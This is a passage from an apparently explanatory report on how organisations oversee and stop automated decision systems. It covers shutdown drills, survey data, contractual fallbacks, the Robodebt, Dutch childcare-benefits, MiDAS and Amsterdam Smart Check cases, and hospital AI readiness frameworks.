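If nobody has reported the fault by 15:00 on Monday, the assessor records a failure and sends in a claimant's complaint so the drill can continue. The faulty repair on Friday tests whether managers under pressure from a backlog will restart the software without checking it. Reports to the authority stay in draft, and everyone who handles them has to know they are fictitious.

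The drill makes some real claimants wait longer. On Tuesday the seven caseworkers without software can decide about 210 claims and the other seven about 630, which leaves 360 of the day's 1,200 waiting. The agency would need about six working days to catch up. Switching the software off for only half a day would halve the delay but might not show how tired the caseworkers get.

A hospital could adapt the drill to its head-scan tool by using old scans for the planted faults and pausing the tool during a night shift, when the fewest radiologists are present. The hospital would pass if those on shift read every urgent scan within its usual time limit. Someone would need authority to end the drill if several real emergencies arrived at once.

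### How many organisations rehearse

The most direct figures come from *The AI Security Gap*, which reports a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. By comparison, 38% reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025.

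A poll covered more than 3,500 professionals worldwide (Norton, *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have*, 2026). Among the 681 in Europe, 59% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system, and 21% said their organisation could do it within half an hour (SecurityBrief UK, *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds*, 2026). Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* adds that 42% were confident they could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to leaders or regulators.

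These are individuals' answers about their employers. Someone who doesn't know the halt time may have a colleague who does, so the poll does not show that 56% of organisations would be slow. However, the respondents do the kinds of work that would normally involve helping to stop a system, so if they don't know, the procedure is probably not well rehearsed. The 21% who gave half an hour may be guessing unless they have tried stopping a system.

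The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 25% of businesses had a formal incident response plan. According to Alston & Bird, a law firm that summarised the results, 40% reported their most disruptive breach externally and 61% acted to prevent another. A business without a plan for cyber incidents is unlikely to have one for AI failures. ISACA's members probably work for larger and better-prepared organisations than the average UK business, so 12% may be too high for employers in general.

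Plans are also much more common than confidence in them. In a survey of more than 600 senior cyber security decision-makers by the security firm Sygnia, 99% had a formal plan, but 73% said they would not be fully ready for a major attack the next day (Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey*). *Enterprises Say They Are Ready for Agentic AI Failures* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that 52% of IT and security leaders in a survey linked to Keepit, which sells data backup, doubted whether their recovery plans covered failures of AI agents. Both companies profit from customers' worry about incidents, so the gap between having a plan and trusting it is more believable than the exact percentages.

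The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires most financial firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year. UK regulators make banks and insurers set an *impact tolerance*, the maximum disruption to a service that they can tolerate, and test whether they can stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. A benefits agency could likewise decide that nobody without other income should wait more than two days for a decision, then test whether the fallback meets that limit.

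A typical continuity test rehearses an outage, though, whereas the system in the drill keeps running and makes plausible mistakes. Some of UK regulators' attention to AI in this area has also gone to attackers. The joint statement quoted in ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey* urges financial firms to plan for cyber security risks from frontier AI, including how they would respond and recover.

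### Whether contracts settle if the fallback is real

Bauer argues that until the EU's high-risk duties start to apply in late 2027, contracts are the only thing that might determine whether a human fallback is real. Bauer is discussing firms that sell professional work made with AI, such as radiology reports, and promise that human experts can take over when the AI fails. Buyers cannot check that promise from the reports, because a firm that has dismissed its radiologists can send out the same reports as one that kept them, until the AI makes a mistake that only a radiologist would have caught.

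A promise to pay when the work fails can separate the two firms, because the one without radiologists would have to pay more often. For the buyer to be fully compensated on average, the promised payment *L* has to satisfy

*L* ≥ *v* ÷ *θ*

where *v* is the value of the work and *θ* is the chance that the buyer can prove a failure. If the work is worth €100,000 and the buyer can prove 80% of failures, the firm has to promise at least €125,000. When the buyer's checker relies on the same AI model as the firm, both may miss the same mistakes. In the middle of the range Bauer assumes for such overlap, *θ* falls from 80% to 48% and the necessary promise rises to about €208,000.

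The promise has value only if the firm can pay and a court will enforce it. US law ties agreed damages to the loss, so a court there might not enforce the full €208,000. English courts can enforce more than the loss if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer knows of no court that has decided whether keeping human experts available is such an interest, and says the model depends on courts accepting that it is.

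Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, is right about the gap in the timetable. In February 2025 the Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made claims easier to prove. But other laws already cover some fallbacks. The Commission's draft guidance describes how DORA requires financial firms to report major IT incidents, and how the NIS2 Directive on cyber security requires essential services to give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Regulators can learn from these reports how a bank or power company coped when a system failed, but they learn less about a benefits agency that has never switched its software off.

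The argument is weakest for a deployer's own fallback. The invented agency would need 40 caseworkers to decide every claim by hand, and no contract with its software provider would enable its 14 caseworkers to do that work. Claimants have no contract with the provider under which they could demand a fallback. The question will remain after December 2027, because Article 26(5) requires suspension but not a fallback, and many older systems will remain outside the Act.

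Contracts can still remove some of the obstacles to stopping a system. A deployer would want terms such as these:

- the right to limit or stop the system at once, with no minimum charge while it is off
- a contact at the provider who answers within hours, including at weekends
- for any human backup the provider promises, the number of cases it can handle each day and how soon it can start
- a joint drill every year, with part of the fee payable only if the provider passes

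A fee that depends on the drill may also avoid the legal uncertainty. Bauer notes that the English rule on penalties does not apply to price adjustments, so such a fee could be easier to enforce than a large payment after a failure. The drill would also give the buyer evidence of whether the backup works before anyone has to rely on it.

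## How public bodies failed to act on warnings about automated benefit decisions

The benefits agency with the faulty update is invented, but public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have used automated systems to pursue large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong. All three had staff, appeal routes and outside supervisors, but the harm continued for nearly two years in Michigan and much longer in the other two.

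Only the Dutch system is known to have included a learned model, meaning software that derives its scoring from past examples. Australia's Robodebt divided one figure and compared the result with another. Michigan's MiDAS, as far as is known, applied programmed rules. An assessor can still ask the same questions of all three, because measuring a detection rate or finding out who may stop a system does not depend on how the system produces its outputs. The difference matters more for finding faults early, because anyone can spot a bad rule by reading it, but finding faults in a learned model requires running it on real cases.

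### Robodebt

Robodebt was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The Department of Human Services divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If the person did not prove this, the department demanded repayment.

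Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she then spends on benefits. Averaging her income over the year assigns her A$1,000 for each of those fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government already held data that contradicted the assumption of steady incomes.

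Before Robodebt, compliance officers averaged a person's income only as a last resort, after seeking better evidence from the person and from third parties. Robodebt dropped that search when the person failed to respond.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. A cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that did not disclose the averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services and deleted the reference to averaging. It also found that some officials honestly saw no difference in principle between the new system and the earlier use of averaging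 as a last resort.

By the end of 2016 critics were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. The department paused it in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. A second senior official, at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The findings against the two officials rest on the balance of probabilities and are not criminal convictions. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. A royal commission later criticised the Ombudsman's office for not getting outside legal advice, and found that the office's report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" (The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*).

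A lawyer at Human Services told the royal commission that he had raised concerns in 2017 (InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023)). Tribunals also rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government obtained the Solicitor-General's advice only in September 2019, and in November, five years after the first legal advice, it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

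Carney counts 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and puts the total of repayments, cancelled debts and later compensation at A$2.4 billion. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaims it from those who were not entitled to it. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how the tax office came to treat parents as fraudsters.

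A machine-learning model used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, to pick out suspicious applications, which staff then checked by hand. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found this use of nationality discriminatory and fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful data processing by the benefits office (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

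The model selected people for scrutiny, but officials' own rules caused much of the harm. If parents had not paid part of their own contribution, or a signature was missing, the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid a contribution by €500 could have to repay the full €10,000. After a separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, the office stopped payments to all their customers at once, without looking at each family.

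Human checks existed, but caseworkers thought it improbable that parents were acting in good faith, and the office handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the first assessor. Between 2012 and 2019, it labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which barred them from affordable repayment plans and could lead to them losing their car or home. A later random check found 94% of such labels unjustified by current standards. That figure includes labels for which the office had not properly recorded a reason, so it does not mean that 94% of the people were innocent.

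Warnings came from many directions over a decade.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The government's lawyer advises that the office can reduce the allowance case by case | The office chooses full repayment, which the lawyer had called "arguable" |
| 2013–2014 | Ministry officials and affected parents describe the severe repayments | Ministers leave the rule in place |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only the unpaid contribution | The social affairs ministry's officials do not agree, and the finance side lets the matter drop |
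| March 2017 | The benefits office's technical coordinator argues for compensation in one group of cases | The management team does not follow the advice |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of the same group | Officials treat it as an isolated case |

DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the coordinator called stopping the benefits illegal in the memo, which became public only in 2020. The responsible junior minister suspended compulsory repayments in November 2019 only because parliament insisted.

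The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The Government of the Netherlands' *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025) recognised the distress of children whom the authorities had taken into care after their families got into difficulty.

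### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 it made fraud findings on its own, some of them on claims dating back to 2007. Bridge Michigan reports that the system's design did not provide for human oversight. According to Government Technology, the state's unemployment agency has acknowledged that about 20,000 of the people it accused this way were innocent.

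Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of the system's 53,633 fraud cases and found 93% of those wrong. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 further findings that had involved a person at some stage, and by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had looked at that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). Human judgement or differences between the cases may partly explain the lower rate. Either way, a person's involvement was weak evidence that an accusation was sound.

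The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency did not give people accused of fraud proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people did appeal were upheld (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the 92% reversal rate overstates the error rate among all findings, but a rate that high should have prompted someone to review a random sample of files.

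The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency could have stopped its automatic fraud findings itself. In autumn 2015 it said that employees would start to double-check them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By the time of that article, FOX 17 had spent a year reporting on people fined tens of thousands of dollars. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its own *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Estimates of how many people it wrongly accused go as high as 40,000. They differ partly because some counts leave out the findings that involved a person.

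### How the same failures recurred

In Australia, the legal warning about Robodebt did not reach the ministers who approved the scheme. In the Netherlands, the tax office read its lawyer's advice and chose the harsher of two options, and the highest administrative court upheld that choice until October 2019. Both organisations had taken legal advice, so asking only whether they had would not have revealed these failures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals sent to cabinet include the legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks competent independent advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt from going ahead without new legislation.

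All three bodies treated complaints as problems with individual cases. An Australian tribunal could cancel one person's debt while the department kept averaging everyone else's income. This can hide a fault in the method, because people who win stop complaining and their cases count as resolved. The royal commission recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. An assessor can ask who sees figures on how often the organisation reverses challenged decisions, and what rate would make that person investigate the method.

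Agencies have more trouble seeing their errors when citizens carry the burden of proof. In Robodebt, a person who did not reply to a letter was given a debt. The Dutch office could reclaim several years of benefits over a single missing document. Someone who moved house, or was too ill to search for old payslips, looks the same in the records as someone who cheated. An agency that counts unanswered letters as confirmed debts will report a low error rate however bad its method is. To find the real rate, it has to contact a random sample of the people who did not respond and work out what they owed.

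Savings targets gave officials a reason not to look for errors. The National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that Robodebt could deliver its projected savings only through automatic averaging, so dropping that faulty step meant giving up the savings. The Dutch benefits office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that such arrangements encouraged officials to look for fraud even where none existed. A wrongful demand counts towards a savings target just as a correct one does. Counting only the sums upheld by an independent re-review would remove part of that incentive.

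Nobody was accountable for the total number of mistakes. The Dutch finance ministry ran the allowance and the social affairs ministry set the policy, so each minister could refer to the other's responsibilities. Senior tax officials wrote of a "dilemma" about groups of parents in which 80% were supposedly in the wrong and 20% in the right, but they had no data to support these figures. By the end of 2019, 280 of the 287 parents in one such group, CAF 11, had received compensation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that 80% were at fault, although compensation was not a ruling on each parent's claim.

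Two Australian inquiries disagree about whether the social services minister should have questioned the proposal. The royal commission thought the minister had reason to ask why the legal obstacle had disappeared from it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this, because the minister was handling 51 proposals from one portfolio for that budget and had to trust what the departments had certified. This is fair to the minister, but it means that the final approval added almost no scrutiny, and that approval from even a very senior person is poor evidence of oversight if that person cannot examine the proposal.

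### Controls that would have passed a checklist

The Robodebt proposal went to cabinet with a checklist that covered whether the law had to change. In late 2013, the Dutch cabinet told parliament that the authorities should distinguish fraud from honest error and act proportionately. The inquiry found that the tax office's hard-line approach was already in full operation at that time. An assessor who collected such documents would have found controls in every case, so the measurements in the right-hand column would have been more useful.

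| System | Controls on paper | Measurement that could have exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Cabinet checklist, a chance to send in evidence, tribunal appeals, the Ombudsman's review | Averaged debts compared with debts worked out from real fortnightly pay |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Manual checks, a right to object, court rulings | Blind re-review of stopped payments and malice labels, with results by nationality |
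| MiDAS | Notices to claimants and a right to appeal | Random sample of fraud findings decided again by hand |

The department could have tested Robodebt's income averaging on a hundred old files in which officers had obtained the person's real fortnightly pay. This would have shown how often averaging produced a false debt. It would not have settled whether averaging was lawful, because even a method that is usually right may not provide the evidence legally required for each debt.

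Michigan's errors could have been detected with the smallest test. If 93% of automatic findings were wrong, a supervisor who picked 20 at random in the first month and decided them again could have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes, too many to be acceptable under any sensible margin of error.

Measuring accuracy would have revealed only part of the Dutch problem. A caseworker who correctly noticed a missing signature had made no error under the office's rules, even if the family then lost a year's allowance. The office also needed to track how severe its correct decisions were, for example with

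severity = amount reclaimed ÷ amount overpaid

The parent who underpaid by €500 had to return €10,000, which is 20 times the underpayment. A monthly list of cases where this ratio was above 2 or 3 would have shown managers and ministers that such cases were not rare. It would not have forced them to act, and several of them already had reports of individual families in severe difficulty.

### The pilot that Amsterdam stopped

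Amsterdam designed Smart Check with these scandals in mind and withdrew it after a short trial. The machine-learning model estimated which welfare applications needed investigation, using 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using interviews and city records.

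The city documented the project thoroughly, and its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved it. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes several impact assessments, training for staff and written instructions against automation bias. One employee would check the model's flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The main objection came from a council that represents welfare recipients. It asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment, but the city continued.

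Amsterdam measured the results of both its welfare fraud algorithm and its caseworkers by the share of each group's applicants they wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the figures.

| Screening method | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
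| Adjusted model, on past applications | Little difference by nationality |
| Adjusted model, in the live pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

In one set of results, the first model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants on one measure and against Dutch applicants on another. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, but among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 33.3% of non-Dutch applicants and 39.6% of Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the first measure because a needless investigation burdens the person investigated. As with the threshold for launch, an organisation should choose its measure before it sees the results.

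In the 2023 pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, because more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias.

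The project team wanted to test for about another year. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping was easier for Amsterdam than for the other three because the pilot was small, the city's budget did not depend on the model, and caseworkers could take over the screening again. The decision did not end unfair treatment, since the city returned to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. People whom the pilot had wrongly flagged still faced an investigation. The case is good evidence that the city could detect and withdraw a failing model, but much weaker evidence about whether its welfare checks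 are fair.

The national tax office still faces similar questions. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), an article by a digital rights group, describes press reports that the data protection authority found about half of the office's selection algorithms, more than 50 in all, to be unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The office considers this exaggerated because the authority's letter only questioned whether the algorithms comply with the law. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) confirms that the office submitted a plan for testing its selection tools by the authority's deadline of 1 December 2025. If the office had routinely tested its tools after the childcare affair, it would have had results to send instead of a plan.

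### The bias in studying scandals

Inquiries examine disasters, so they cannot show how common the same conditions are where nothing went badly wrong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agencies with automated benefit checks, 600 have savings targets. Ten agencies have a scandal, and eight of those ten have a target. Targets appear in 80% of the scandals, yet about 99% of the agencies with targets had no scandal. The risk is still higher with a target (1.3% against 0.5%), but nobody could work that out from the ten scandals alone.

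Amsterdam shared some features with the failures. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and overruled welfare recipients' representatives. If the pilot had gone wrong on a large scale, an inquiry would probably have listed both among the causes. Hindsight also makes the warnings in Australia and the Netherlands seem clearer than they were, because inquiries look for the memos that proved right and have little reason to count those that proved wrong.

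Journalists face the same difficulty. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* acknowledges that earlier reporting, including Lighthouse's own, concentrated on the worst uses of these systems. A fairer sample would include systems that agencies quietly dropped or that ran for years without trouble. The Dutch Algorithm Register could help find some of them because it marks systems as out of use, but its entries are less useful for learning why a system ended. Smart Check's entry, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff, and it does not mention what happened in the pilot.

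## Readiness frameworks in hospitals and health systems

A *readiness framework* is a structured list of conditions for rating an organisation's preparation for AI. Raters can use it to look for weaknesses before a scandal exposes them. Health care has produced dozens, which differ in who does the rating and what counts as evidence. The main ones list committees, policies and training as conditions, but seldom proof that staff can catch an error or stop a tool.

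### How a maturity model works

A maturity model is a readiness framework that describes what an organisation does at each stage of development. The organisation looks for the stage that matches its own practice. The Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA) is a recent maturity model for hospitals.

In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) built HAIRA from existing guidance. They searched the medical database PubMed for publications from 2019 to 2024 and narrowed 2,351 results to documents that offered broad guidance on introducing AI in health care. They report reviewing 35 frameworks in the abstract but list 29 in the results section and its table. An earlier version, the 2024 preprint *Advancing Healthcare AI Governance*, used 22.

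The researchers sorted the recommendations into seven domains:

- organisational structure: who is responsible for AI
- problem formulation: which clinical problem a tool should solve
- external evaluation: how the hospital judges a product before it buys
- algorithm development: how the hospital builds or customises models
- model evaluation: how it tests a model on its own patients
- deployment and integration: how it trains staff and fits the tool into their work
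- monitoring and maintenance: how it checks the tool after launch

The 29 frameworks covered fewer than four of these domains on average, and only two covered all seven.

Hussein and colleagues then defined five levels based on differences in resources, scope and decision rights in the documents. The levels therefore reflect what experts recommend for hospitals of different sizes, and the researchers did not check them against records of how real hospitals developed. The monitoring domain illustrates how the levels differ.

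| Level | Monitoring and maintenance | What is new at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Staff react to users' reports | |
| 2. Defined | Regular performance reviews with basic measures | Someone checks without waiting for a complaint |
| 3. Established | Defined measures with thresholds for intervention | The hospital decides beforehand which results require action |
| 4. Advanced | Real-time monitoring with automated alerts | Software watches between reviews |
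| 5. Leading | Predictive monitoring | The hospital tries to foresee failures |

Suppose an update to the head-scan tool raises the share of bleeds it misses from 10% to 18%. A Level 1 hospital finds out when a radiologist complains. At Level 2, the next scheduled review shows the new figure, and a committee then has to discuss whether it is bad enough to matter. A Level 3 hospital has already decided what is bad enough, for example by writing down that it will restrict the tool if it misses more than 12% of bleeds.

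Level 4 adds less in this case because software that counts alerts in real time still cannot count missed bleeds until someone has read the scans independently. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 also takes far fewer resources, because it mostly means making a decision in advance, whereas Level 4 requires advanced computing infrastructure and research teams.

The overall rating follows a weakest-link rule:

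overall level = lowest level reached in any of the seven domains

A hospital that reaches Level 4 in three domains, Level 3 in three others and Level 2 in monitoring averages 3.3, but HAIRA places it at Level 2, the level of its weakest domain. Hussein and colleagues defend this rule by pointing out that one missing control can undermine strong capabilities elsewhere. The rule suits oversight well, since excellent validation before launch is little help if nobody notices that an update has changed the tool.

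The rule works badly in the algorithm development domain. At Level 1 a hospital uses only validated commercial products, at Level 2 it customises them to a limited extent, and at Level 3 it has some ability to develop its own. Read literally, this keeps a hospital that uses unmodified products at Level 1, however carefully it tests and monitors them. Hussein and colleagues may not intend this, because their worked example of Level 3 mentions three requirements that a hospital could meet without writing any code: a named governing body with decision rights, documented local validation with subgroup checks, and live monitoring with a route for reporting incidents.

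HAIRA can also rate a single department. Radiology might be at Level 4 in a hospital that is otherwise at Level 2, because radiologists started using AI earlier. Reporting either level alone would hide this difference.

### Who rates whom, and on what evidence

Hospitals rate themselves on the HAIRA scale by marking each criterion as present or absent. A manager has a reason to be generous if they want the board to approve more AI tools, or strict if they want a bigger monitoring budget. The rating also depends on how the manager interprets phrases such as "basic metrics".

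The National Health Service (NHS) in England takes a different approach, starting from possible harm. NHS England and the Health Foundation, a charity, commissioned the AI Readiness Project, whose team reviewed research, interviewed experts and held workshops with professionals and the public. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Shaping Safer AI Adoption* describes the project's two products. The AI Readiness Assurance Framework helps an organisation decide whether to adopt a technology. It has five categories of harm (external, financial, operational, service outcomes and workforce) and five groups of controls against them (organisational structure, human capital, problem formulation, adoption integration, and evaluation and monitoring). The AI Readiness Checklist then helps the organisation assess whether it can safely use a specific tool.

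For the head-scan tool, a hospital might list missed bleeds under service outcomes and radiologists' loss of skill under workforce. It would then look for a control against each risk, such as regular sessions in which radiologists read scans without the tool. This ties readiness to a particular system more directly than HAIRA does.

The project also counts failing to adopt useful AI as a possible harm, so a hospital cannot assume that refusing it is safe. The team was still collecting feedback on both products in May 2026, and the University of Birmingham's *AI Readiness Checklist project* page lists an end date of 31 December 2026.

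In the United States, the best-known guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health care organisations, technology companies and patient groups. Their *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from September 2025, has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Nobody rates hospitals against it, and the Joint Commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, said in CHAI's announcement that it was meant for organisations "to self-govern with AI".

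In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification for hospitals and health systems. CHAI had published playbooks on putting the guidance into practice the week before, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman says the playbooks cover policies and oversight committees, risk assessments, management of tools over their lifetime, responsible data use and vendor oversight. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification does not validate individual AI products.

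| Instrument | Who rates | What they rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIRA | The hospital | The whole organisation or one department | Each criterion present or absent |
| NHS framework | The care provider | Its ability to make an informed choice about adopting AI | Possible harms and the controls against them |
| NHS checklist | The care provider | Its ability to use one tool safely | Harms of that tool, existing controls and gaps |
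| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | The organisation, informally | Its own policies and processes | None prescribed |
| Joint Commission certification | The Joint Commission | The organisation's governance and practices | What the organisation can show in five areas |

An outside reviewer has less reason than a manager to overrate the hospital, but the value of certification depends on what the reviewer examines. In a Healthcare Dive interview, Joint Commission executives mentioned a governance structure, data protection, a registry of AI products and changes to them, monitoring, and training for specific roles and uses. A reviewer can check the registry by picking three tools from the wards and seeing whether it lists the versions in use.

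The Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025) covers a different certification, but it suggests how reviews for the AI certification might work. An account executive phones the applicant to go through its application and confirm that its computers and internet connection work, so part of the review probably takes place online. If reviewers handle the AI certification the same way, they will find it easier to read policies and interview managers than to watch how a nurse responds to an alert at night.

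### The same six questions for each framework

An assessor who already has a hospital's readiness rating needs to know how much of the oversight assessment it covers. The table compares how the frameworks address six parts of oversight capacity. The NHS project's summary contains no specific requirement for any of the six, so the NHS column gives the group of controls where each part seems to belong.

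| Part of oversight capacity | HAIRA | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Likely NHS control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers' skill | User training | Role-specific training and a record of how users receive it | Human capital |
| Time | No standard for time per case | No standard for time per case | Human capital |
| Authority | A committee with decision rights | A governance structure with a designated leader | Organisational structure |
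| Override data | Monitoring measures, but no override figures | Quality monitoring, but no override figures | Evaluation and monitoring |
| Ability to halt | Thresholds for intervention | No requirement | Adoption integration |
| Incident drills | A reporting route, but no drill | Incident reports and a plan for data breaches, but no drill | Evaluation and monitoring |

A hospital could meet nearly every requirement in the two middle columns with a document. Both frameworks also call for test results, but only on how the tool performs. For example, the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance calls for hospitals to test tools regularly and compare outputs with known values, and HAIRA's Level 3 requires documented local validation. Neither framework calls for hospitals to measure what share of the tool's errors its users catch.

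The difference is clearest for authority. HAIRA requires a committee that can make decisions, which matters when somebody has to suspend a tool. It does not require that junior doctors be able to reject an output without getting into trouble. The Polish job centres described earlier had clear lines of authority, and managers used that authority to stop advisers from disagreeing with the software.

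The training requirement has the same weakness. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarises it as role-specific training plus documentation and guidance on each tool. The briefing before the knee-scan trial would probably meet this requirement, yet the AI's errors misled the clinicians.

The guidance warns that overreliance on AI could diminish human judgement, and says hospitals should treat unsafe recommendations and sharp drops in performance after an update as patient safety events. It also recommends sending de-identified reports to an independent body that can look for patterns across hospitals. This could reveal faults too rare for one hospital to notice, but it would miss errors that nobody reports.

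These gaps may partly reflect how Hussein and colleagues chose their sources. They wanted frameworks that cover the whole life of a tool, so they excluded guidance on a single aspect, such as monitoring. They would therefore have excluded a detailed guide to testing whether clinicians catch AI errors. They acknowledge that their approach may leave out deep treatments of individual topics.

HAIRA mentions close study of how people use a tool, but only at Level 5, which it describes as an aspiration for top academic centres. Hospitals at that level might track users' mouse and eye movements. Most hospitals could learn more about how well users catch errors from planted test cases, which need no special equipment. A framework that introduced test cases at Level 2 or 3 would give ordinary hospitals a reason to use them.

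### What the frameworks rest on

A wider review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, suggests that these gaps are common. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues searched eight academic databases and other sources for frameworks published between November 2014 and March 2026. They screened 163 of the 10,175 database records in full, and 11 qualified. Websites and reference lists supplied another eight, making 19 frameworks.

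| Process | Frameworks that include it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Validation or evaluation | 18 |
| Data governance | 17 |
| Risk assessment and management | 17 |
| Maintenance and monitoring | 16 |
| Identifying the need or problem | 14 |
| Integration into clinical work | 9 |

Integration here means examining how a tool will fit into or change the way clinicians work. Of the six processes, it is the most likely to reveal problems such as a radiologist having 20 seconds for a task that needs two minutes. Nearly every framework covers whether the model works, but fewer than half cover how it will affect the people who use it. Even those that do may address integration only by recommending a committee.

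Only six of the 19 frameworks came from primary studies, meaning research that collected its own data. The others drew on existing literature, expert opinion or the experience of the people who wrote them. Their advice can still be sound, and a hospital hardly needs a trial to justify keeping a list of its AI tools. But many of the frameworks may repeat the same earlier recommendations, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The 18 frameworks that recommend validation, for example, do not amount to 18 independent findings that it protects patients.

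Alami and colleagues also rated the frameworks on five criteria, each from 1 to 7. Of the 19 frameworks, 17 scored 3 or less on implementability, which covers feasibility, barriers, resources and sustainability, and 14 scored 3 or less on the methods used to develop them. They sorted the overall scores into thirds, so a "high quality" rating means only that a framework scored better than most others. Several in the top group got 53% of the available points.

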